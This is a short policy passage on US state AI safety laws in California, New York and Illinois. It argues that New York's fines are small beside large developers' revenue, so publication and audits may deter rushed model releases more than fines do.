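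California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028. New York can fine a developer up to 1 million dollars for a first violation. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, so the largest first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, which is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a leading model a few months early. Publication and audits may matter more, because customers, insurers and courts need to know that a developer has rushed before they can penalise it.
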